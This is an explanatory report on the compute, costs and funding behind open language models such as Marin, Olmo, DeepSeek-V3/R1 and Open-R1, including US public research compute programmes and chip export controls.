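The table shows percentages of correct answers before post-training. Only Marin and Olmo 2 are fully open.

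| Test | Marin 32B | Olmo 2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 tests | 65.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 65.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 65.7 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 65.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 74.7 | 71.9 | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1 | 76.4 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.3 | 12.7 | 36.3 | 25.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.7 | 23.8 | 48.8 | 17.6 |

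Marin beat Olmo 2, previously the best fully open model of this size, on 14 of the 19 tests. Its average score is level with Google's Gemma 3 and three points below Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Much of the gap to Qwen comes from mathematics.

The comparison with Gemma depends on the choice of tests. Marin beat Gemma on 9 of these 19 tests but on 24 of the 42 in the post on Google's blog, so the two are best treated as equal. On the longer list, Marin also tied with Olmo 3 32B, which a much larger team released a month later, though Olmo was clearly better at mathematics and programming.

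### What free TPUs can do for academics

Other academics have also replicated models on free TPUs. In 2023, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, made OpenLLaMA, a copy of Meta's first Llama models, partly on chips from the TPU Research Cloud. They trained each model on a trillion tokens and reported a speed of about 2,200 tokens per second per v4 chip for the 7-billion-parameter version. At that speed, which is roughly a third of the chip's peak, 256 chips would finish the run in three weeks. The students thanked Google engineers for helping to speed up the training, which suggests that Google gave them more than chip time.

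Google's grants vary widely in size. The 17-year-old who trained the smallest GPT-2 in 2020 had a preemptible pod for a week, while Marin had a thousand reserved chips for months. Marin had two well-known Stanford researchers behind it and published results that showed Google's chips and software at their best. An applicant with an equally good idea but no reputation would be unlikely to get as much.

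In the summer of 2025, Hall thought Marin had reached the limit of what one full-time employee could do with borrowed infrastructure and spare chips. Jeff Hammerbacher, chief executive of the non-profit Open Athena, offered to take the project in. Hammerbacher and the investor David Siegel had founded Open Athena with two others in 2024 to give universities access to frontier AI. Over the next year, Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten.

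### Forecasting the result before the run

A group with one large allocation can't start again if it finds out halfway that its design doesn't work at full size. Marin's staff therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to predict the loss at the planned size. For big runs, they also preregister the forecast by publishing it before training starts, so that they can't adjust it afterwards.

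In spring 2026 the team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. This took about 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. The published forecast was a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the result was within 1% of it. Another model, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. It took slightly more compute and also finished within 1% of its target. Neither run had sudden jumps in loss.

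A 1% error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. By the Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced model with the same loss as GPT-3 would need about 50% more compute to lower that loss by 1%. Marin's results are still useful because they show that nothing went badly wrong as the models grew.

In the 129B run, the hardware and software lost almost half of the theoretical gain from a better design. The new recipe needed 6.7 times less compute in theory than Marin's earlier one, which used every parameter for every token, but training on v4 TPUs was only 3.6 times as fast.

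### Nvidia GPUs from Jensen Huang's foundation

The next model was far too big for the chips Marin had been using. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens. That requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken almost seven months on the v4-2048 slice even at 50% utilisation.

The foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the compute. The cloud company CoreWeave, which had lent GPUs to EleutherAI in 2021, supplied the machines. The grant supports Marin's computing for the coming year. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) does not give the grant's value.

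The simplest explanation for why Marin left TPUs is that the gift came as Nvidia chips. Before the launch, the team had to adapt its training software and infrastructure from Google's cloud to GPUs at CoreWeave. Most of the software uses JAX, a Google library that also runs on GPUs, so the move was easier than a complete rewrite.

Huang said that researchers need frontier-scale models they can build and study themselves. He also has an obvious business interest, as Google did when it started lending TPUs. Marin publishes its code, so other laboratories can now copy a tested method for training a very large model on Nvidia's newest systems instead of Google's. The gift is no less useful to Marin, but both of Marin's main sponsors have had ties to companies that want researchers to adopt their chips.

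*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the engineers got 768 GB200 GPUs on 15 July 2026, several weeks earlier than expected, and had to produce the best model they could by December. They planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for an H100, the GPUs would have cost about $6 million from delivery until training ended in early November. Their real value is higher, because a GB200 is much more powerful than an H100.

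### Fitting the model to the machine

The December deadline influenced almost every technical choice. Each week, the team asked whether it would have a better model by then if it started training immediately or spent another week making the software faster. It also kept the design close to its two earlier mixture-of-experts models, because those had trained smoothly and a radical change would have made that less useful as evidence.

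Dial worried most about faults that nobody had thought to look for, so the team used the GPUs as heavily as possible in the month before launch. One problem, which a short test would almost certainly have missed, appeared only on GPUs. In about one run in ten, roughly once in 10,000 steps, a calculation split across several chips gave a wrong result and damaged the model's last layer.

Another setting, a learning rate, had looked safe but was close to failure. When the team raised it by 20%, the largest spikes in the corrections grew from about 6 to about 60 times their typical size. With a 40% increase, they reached 700 times. The team changed how it trained that part of the model, and the spikes disappeared.

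Memory was less of an obstacle for Marin than it had been for smaller groups. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs about 8.6 terabytes, which would fill 44 GB200s. Nvidia sells these GPUs in racks of 72, called NVL72, with a very fast network inside each rack, so a single rack could hold the whole model. Marin's 768 GPUs equal just under 11 racks.

The network within the rack mattered because of the mixture-of-experts design. The main component of each layer has 384 small networks, called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token. GPUs can fetch the experts' parameters from one another as needed, but this moves a great deal of data. Marin instead left the experts where they were and sent the tokens to them, as Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*. This let the team train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with about the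 same number active.

An expert can be assigned more tokens than it has room for. Marin's first version gave each expert a fixed capacity and dropped the excess, which was 3.4% of assignments. A token dropped from one expert could still go to the others it had been assigned. During the run, the team switched to a method that handles uneven numbers of tokens.

### How much of the hardware the run used

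The run began in the second half of August, and pretraining finished on 5 November, so it took roughly 80 days. The average speed follows from this:

2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (768 GPUs × 80 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 470 teraFLOP/s per GPU

A GB200 can perform about 2,500 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was about 19%. Wojdyla reports 21.5%. The difference is small enough that interruptions and the computation left out of the rule of six could explain it.

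Apertus reached almost a third of its chips' peak, but it uses all its parameters for every token, so its GPUs didn't have to send tokens back and forth between experts. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, which NVIDIA's own software can train at 606 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB200s. Marin averaged about three-quarters of that speed per GPU on three times as many GPUs. This is a good result for ten people who had just switched to a new kind of chip, although the two models differ and NVIDIA has since reached 1,648 teraFLOP/s on the next version of the hardware.

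Open Athena calls the run the largest "open and live" one in history. The model has more than seven times as many parameters as Apertus 70B, but training it took only about 37% as much compute because so few of those parameters are active. Apertus is still the largest fully open run by compute. Marin's run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, compared with 6 million for Apertus, mostly because it required less arithmetic and partly because each GPU ran faster.

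Hall wrote in September that the run was going "almost boringly well". The system recovered from hardware failures by itself, and the staff on call didn't need pagers. Before the run, Marin had published a forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a collection of texts for measuring loss. Open Athena described this forecast as a minimum, because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The team did change the mix of training text partway through, so the final score will test the forecasting method less strictly than if the mix had stayed the same.

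Pretraining ended almost four weeks before the announced date of 1 December. The team now plans to post-train the model and, as part of that, run its first large experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. The team kept the design close to published ones so that it could apply what other laboratories have learned about post-training.

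## Olmo and American public research compute

Marin compared its 32-billion-parameter model with Olmo, the fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014, is a Seattle non-profit with about 200 employees. Unlike EleutherAI in its volunteer years, it had a rich patron who paid for salaries as well as chips. In 2025 it also won $152 million from the US government and Nvidia to build open models for science. Most American researchers who need public compute apply for far smaller amounts, through programmes that share machines among hundreds of teams.

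### From a Finnish supercomputer to H100 clusters

Ai2 trained the first Olmo, released in February 2024, on other organisations' machines. It used up to 1,024 AMD GPUs on LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, and got access through AMD and CSC, the Finnish centre that runs LUMI. MosaicML, owned by Databricks, provided another 216 Nvidia A100s. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model on both systems to check that its code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips, and the two versions performed almost identically.

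Ai2 had two clusters of H100 GPUs for Olmo 2. The company Cirrascale ran one for Ai2 in Austin, Texas, with 1,024 GPUs, and the other, with 1,280, was at Google Cloud. Ai2 trained the largest Olmo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, on the Google cluster. In March 2025, Ai2 reported that this model beat GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, on a set of academic tests.

The table shows the largest model in each release, with compute from the rule of six.

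| Release | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | February 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 2 | March 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10²² |

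Compute rose about twelvefold when Ai2 moved to large H100 clusters, then levelled off. Both 2026 releases in the table took much less.

### What Olmo 3 cost

Developers usually give the cost of a model as GPU-hours multiplied by a market price. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, instead gives the time that passed. About 56 days went by between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers. Ai2 had set aside 1,024 H100s for the project throughout:

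56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs ≈ 1.376 million GPU-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $2.75 million. For comparison, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Averaged over the 56 days, each GPU did about 236 teraFLOP/s of useful pretraining work, or 24% of an H100's peak. The chips ran faster than this during pretraining itself, because the 56 days also include post-training. In the post-training stage that taught the model to prefer the better of two answers, a full set of trial runs to find the learning rate needed about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per job, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to similar faults.

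After the release, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. It published the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, in December 2025, and *Olmo 3* ranks it as the best fully open model of its size. The extra run took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 1.376 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1, but that is the original figure and excludes the extra run.

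Experiments cost far more than that. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work accounts for 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole project would have used about 7.6 million GPU-hours, worth $15 million, or 5.6 times the compute used for the final model. In his budget model, Cottier guessed that this ratio would be 2 for a leading laboratory and 5 for four people with modest experience. Ai2 is an experienced team, so his guess of 2 was probably too low, at least for teams that try out new designs.

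Some of the exploration has made later models more efficient to train. Olmo Hybrid replaces some of the attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, with layers that keep a running summary of the text. Ai2 reports that it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on the MMLU benchmark with 49% fewer training tokens.

Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, uses a similar design in five sizes, starting at 275 million parameters. Ai2 made it for researchers who want to study how models learn but have little hardware. Many of them have relied on Pythia, a suite of models that EleutherAI published in 2023. Its largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Olmicro model took about a week to train on 128 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, while the smallest needed about a day of pretraining on eight. On Ai2's own tests, the largest averages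 56.5, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly bigger model that trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also published 1,707 checkpoints from the training runs, so others can see when a skill appears or resume training from any checkpoint with a different method.

### Who pays for Ai2

Paul Allen's company funded Ai2 at first, and later his estate did. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work on the largest models. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that such work is "really hard" inside a non-profit, and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

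Microsoft hired Farhadi later that month. It also hired Ai2's former chief operating officer and two leading researchers: Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's image and video models. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with money for specific proposals, and would favour practical uses of AI over building open models. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded. A spokesperson for the foundation said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the foundation was still working out its wider strategy. GeekWire reported that the foundation's head, Lynda Stuart, left in May.

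Other donors also like applied projects. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported in November that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of Google's weather models into an open tool for climate projections. That is more than twice what the Olmo 3 run cost, but it is for climate work.

Ai2 says it will keep building open language models. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead the team's research. The 2025 award provides much of the hardware for this work.

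### The NSF and Nvidia award

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, announced the award in August 2025. NSF contributes $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the five-year Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. GeekWire described the total as a mix of funding and infrastructure, so Nvidia probably gave part of its share as hardware, which costs Nvidia less to provide than it would cost Ai2 to buy.

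The award's most visible purchase is a cluster of B300 GPUs near Austin, which Ai2 began using in May 2026, nine months after the announcement. Ai2 (2025) named Supermicro as the server supplier and Cirrascale as the operator. The award also pays for research teams at four state universities (Washington, Hawaii at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico) and for training people to use AI in science.

In return, Ai2 must build what NSF calls a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists, able to handle images and other data as well as text. Peddie, in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*, writes that Ai2 will release them with complete weights and training data. NSF's announcement doesn't specify how many models Ai2 must build, their sizes or any deadlines. Like CoreWeave's terms for EleutherAI, the requirement to release the models openly changes little for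 the recipient, because Ai2 already published its weights, data and code.

The award is large for academic research but small for frontier AI. If Ai2 spent all $152 million on H100s at $2 an hour, it could repeat the Olmo 3 run 55 times. At the cost per operation that Karpathy achieved in January 2026, the same money would pay for less than a fifth of a training run the size of Grok 4's.

The US Department of Energy chose a different arrangement for Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing that it announced with the start-up Arcee in July 2026. The department's laboratories will supply scientific data, realistic tasks and experts to judge the results, but Arcee AI (2026) says it has to secure the compute itself. These terms suit a company that has already paid for a large training run, but a university group without GPUs could not accept them.

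### What other researchers can apply for

American academics can get free computing time on public machines through two linked schemes. NSF funds the older one, ACCESS, which allocates time on research computers around the country and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its smallest awards require only a short application and give up to 400,000 credits, which researchers exchange for hours at a rate that depends on the machine. The next two tiers go up to 1.5 million and 3 million credits. The largest awards have no fixed limit, but applicants must compete for them with a full proposal.

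The newer program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), is specifically for AI. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. In January 2024, NSF launched a much smaller pilot, which pools time on government machines with contributions from more than 25 companies and other private partners. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

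In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the organisations that provide machines, run the website where researchers apply, and train users, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Because the centre organises access to other organisations' chips, the award is little guide to how many GPUs researchers will get. A group of senators has reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR permanently. NSF's current funding for ACCESS ends in 2027.

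In a third programme, NSF will spend $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, in which universities, states, companies and donors pool their money to build computing centres. NSF's share pays for coordination, technical staff and teaching, so this programme also leaves others to fund most of the hardware. States with rich universities and donors will find it easier to raise that money.

### One Olmo run in ordinary allocations

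The number of GPU-hours in an ACCESS or NAIRR award varies with the machine and the project. Allocations on Stanford University's cluster, Marlowe, are easier to compare with Olmo's training because both use H100s. Marlowe has 248 of them for more than 190 research groups, and Stanford gives each lead researcher who is new to the machine 5,000 free GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 26 days. The Olmo 3 run used as many GPU-hours as 275 of these allocations. Marlowe would need more than seven months to repeat it, even if it ran nothing else.

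An award of 5,000 H100-hours is still useful. At Olmo 3's average speed, it provides about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is twice the compute used to train the original GPT-2 and enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 700 billion tokens. It would be enough to pretrain the smallest Olmicro model several times. A researcher could also use it to test a new training method, starting from one of Ai2's checkpoints, or to check whether a model has memorised part of its training text.

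Even adapting an existing large model to new languages takes much more than Stanford's starting allocation. Singapore's SEA-LION project further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on 200 billion tokens, mainly to improve its South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts this at about 76,000 GPU-hours, or 15 starting allocations. At the same speed, a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or two allocations. Even the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took as much as 22 allocations.

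NAIRR can therefore support small models, adaptations of medium-sized ones and a lot of analysis. To support an Olmo run, it would have to commit about a thousand H100s to one team for eight weeks, plus several times that much compute for the experiments beforehand. That would be hard to justify in a programme that has to serve 900 teams.

Some universities can do more with their own hardware. Harvard's Kempner Institute is expanding its cluster to 1,144 GPUs, according to *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026). If every GPU were as fast as an H100, the cluster could repeat the Olmo 3 run in about 50 days. A researcher at a small college has nothing comparable and depends on the national schemes.

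### One laboratory or many groups

Indian experts disagree about whether to concentrate subsidised GPUs on a few strong applicants, and NSF faces the same choice. Spreading GPUs evenly would rule out large training runs. If the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3 were divided equally among the 900 teams and educators in the NAIRR pilot, each would get about 1,500, or roughly one H100 for nine weeks, which is too little to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

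Ai2 argues that an open laboratory also saves compute for everyone else. If 82% of the effort is exploration and Ai2 publishes what it learned, other groups don't have to repeat the experiments. The Brown University students' copy of GPT-2 provides some good evidence for this. It succeeded where Leahy's failed, most likely because the students started from the settings of Grover, which Ai2 had helped to develop.

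Research groups don't always use the lessons that others publish. Olmo 2 already included QK-Norm, yet Marin started its 32-billion-parameter run without it and added it only when the run became unstable. The direct saving also goes only to the few groups that can afford a large training run. Hundreds of others benefit instead by studying models they could never have trained. Yuan He, a former research associate at Oxford, told Ai2 that he could study a model's training data only because the model was fully open. Ai2 chose that testimonial, and it has not published a count of the GPU-hours that its openness saves.

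A programme that divided compute among many groups could offer more than the 1,500 GPU-hour figure implies, because the award lasts five years. If NSF had spent its $75 million on H100s at $2 an hour and divided them among the same 900 recipients, each would have had more than 8,000 GPU-hours a year. This is an upper limit, since a real programme also has to pay for staff and support. But it would let hundreds of groups choose their own questions, including ones unrelated to language models. Because the award funds one laboratory instead, Ai2 decides what to train, and outsiders can only study the result.

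Allen and Taufer, computing professors in Wyoming and Tennessee, worry about concentration across American research funding. In the 2025 fiscal year, NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it accepted fell from 26% to 19%. The Ai2 award can't explain much of the decline, because NSF's part, spread over five years, comes to $15 million a year, less than 0.2% of the agency's budget of about $9 billion.

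NSF's EPSCoR programme is for states that receive little research money. Allen and Taufer report that, among leading research universities, the median computing department in those states spent $6.1 million on research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. They suspect that researchers in EPSCoR states can join large projects more easily than they can lead them. OMAI fits this pattern, since three of its four partner universities are in EPSCoR states (Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico), while Ai2, a well-funded institute in Seattle, leads the project.

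National schemes that are open to everyone don't spread compute evenly either. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, those with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users on NSF's shared machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the NAIRR pilot, which may have reached more small institutions. They also don't show that applicants were treated unfairly, because R1 universities employ more of the people who need large computers. But those universities also have more of the time and experienced staff needed to write a good proposal.

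Relying on one laboratory also carries a staffing risk. NSF had paid partly for a team's experience, and a company with far more compute could hire much of that team away. Within seven months of the award, Microsoft hired Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo and was one of OMAI's lead investigators. She kept her post at the University of Washington, a partner in the project, and the principal investigator, Noah Smith, stayed at Ai2. Planned work continued, and the cluster opened in May. The loss of a few people would hardly matter if the funding were spread across hundreds of small grants.

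On balance, the case for funding at least one large open run is strong, because small allocations become much more useful when researchers have a documented model to work on. There is less reason to always give that run to the same institute, since Marin and the Swiss universities now also publish large models together with their data, which hardly anyone else did when Ai2 started Olmo. NSF could have several groups compete for a block of about 1.5 million GPU-hours every year or two, and leave the rest of its hardware to smaller projects. The winner would also need money for engineers and for the experiments before the run, which by Ai2's estimate could take more than four times as much compute as the run itself.

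## DeepSeek-R1: training and reproduction under chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had fewer chips to choose from than Ai2, Marin and the Swiss universities, which could use any they could buy, borrow or get through a grant. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. On several tests of mathematics and programming, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. Within weeks, other groups were trying to reproduce R1.

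### What the controls restrict

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell certain chips to China. The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both a calculation score of 4,800 and a communication speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that stayed below either limit needed no licence, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China. It does AI arithmetic as fast as an H100 and scores about 15,800, more than three times the calculation limit. But its NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, runs at 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900, as DeepSeek engineers report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

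In October 2023 the government dropped the communication limit, so a chip's calculation speed alone could make it require a licence. DeepSeek could therefore buy new H800s freely for only about seven months. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a full-speed connection but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate (teraFLOP/s) | Connection to other GPUs (GB/s) | Sale to China |
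|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | Licences available since January 2026, with conditions |

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

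### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

R1 is a post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Most of R1's compute went into training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in just under two months. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the compute of Apertus 70B and a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B.

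Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million. Many investors took this for the cost of developing the model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day in January 2025. The figure leaves out:

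- **Earlier research.** The technical report explicitly excludes previous research and trial runs on the design, methods and data. If exploration made up 82% of the effort, as Ai2 estimates for some of its own work, the GPU time for the whole project would have cost about $31 million.
- **The hardware.** DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. At $27,000 per GPU, the price that Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ* gives for an H200, 2,048 GPUs would cost $55 million. The network would add about $9 million, using the cost per GPU that Zhao and colleagues give.
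- **Staff and data.** The total counts only GPU-hours.
- **Another model's training.** In post-training, V3 learned partly from answers that an early R1 model had written. The 5,000 GPU-hours are far too few to include training that model.

The figure is plausible for the final run alone. It implies about 343 teraFLOP/s of useful work per GPU in pretraining, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. That is only slightly better than in Apertus's training, so a hidden supply of GPUs isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's numbers.

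### How DeepSeek saved compute

The sparse design saved the most arithmetic. In most of V3's layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus a separate expert that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for each one.

A mixture-of-experts model works well only if its experts share the work evenly. DeepSeek added an adjustable bonus to the scores that determine which experts process each token. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. Unlike Marin's model, which dropped some tokens at first, DeepSeek-V3 never had to drop any.

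DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover such a narrow range that one very large value can make the other numbers scaled with it inaccurate. DeepSeek therefore scaled its numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group.

The chip also kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, the engineers moved the running total to a 32-bit format after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. The Apertus team had to give up its attempt at 8-bit training.

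Both of these savings would have been just as useful on H100s, and neither had much to do with the H800's slow connection. The sparse design made that connection more of a problem, because tokens have to travel between GPUs to reach their experts. Without countermeasures, V3's GPUs would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation.

To reduce the time GPUs lost to communication, DeepSeek relied mainly on a schedule called DualPipe. DeepSeek used the same assembly line of layers as the Apertus team, but DualPipe feeds text into both ends, so each GPU has two batches and can calculate with one while exchanging data for the other. Nearly all communication therefore took place during calculation. To do this, DeepSeek had to store two copies of the parameters and reserve 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for moving data.

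DeepSeek made other choices more directly because of the H800's limits. Unlike the Apertus team, it did not split individual layers across the GPUs in a server during training, because the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth made this inefficient. It also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A GPU sends the token once to each of those servers, where NVLink passes it to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the network between servers would have to carry twice as much data.

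Even this last measure is not purely a response to export controls. It relies on NVLink being faster than the network between servers. On the H800, NVLink is about four times as fast as that network, and the advantage would be larger on an H100.

### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model solves harder problems if it learns to write out long chains of reasoning first, but it did not publish its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that works. DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which started from the pretrained V3 and learned by reinforcement learning alone, without any human examples of reasoning. Each training step went as follows:

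- The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
- A program scored every answer. It compared a mathematical result with the known solution or ran the code on test cases, and checked that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer.
- The software compared each answer with the other 15 to the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores

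- Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to suit the model's current ability, which is hard when the starting model is weak.

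This method, called GRPO, also needs less hardware than the usual alternative, which trains a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although the scoring did not directly reward length. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

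To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 on other subjects such as writing and translation, and trained V3 on the whole set. A second round of reinforcement learning followed. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

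Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours costs $294,000, about 5% of the figure for training V3. This excludes the cost of training V3, the base model, and of DeepSeek's trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s.

### Open-R1 and other reproductions

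DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data or its full settings. It also published six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek started with existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and trained them on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1.

Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project in late January 2025 to supply the missing parts. *Open R1* sets out three steps: reproduce the distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, then the full sequence from a pretrained model to R1. It marks only the distillation step as complete, in May 2025.

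The largest documented use of compute was to generate data. Hugging Face's February 2025 progress report, *Open R1*, describes running R1 on 512 H100s to write 800,000 solutions to 400,000 mathematics problems. Each GPU produced 15 solutions an hour at first and 25 after a software change, so the job took between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours. The team then discarded problems without a correct solution, which left 220,000 problems.

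According to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, the training itself needed only a single server with eight GPUs. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics on 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, programming and science. The table compares the resulting model's percentage of correct answers with that of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, both measured by Hugging Face.

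| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The two models perform about equally, except on MATH-500, where DeepSeek's leads. The AIME difference means little, because the test has only 30 problems. Hugging Face's measurements of DeepSeek's model on AIME range from 43.3% to 51.3%, while DeepSeek reports 55.5%.

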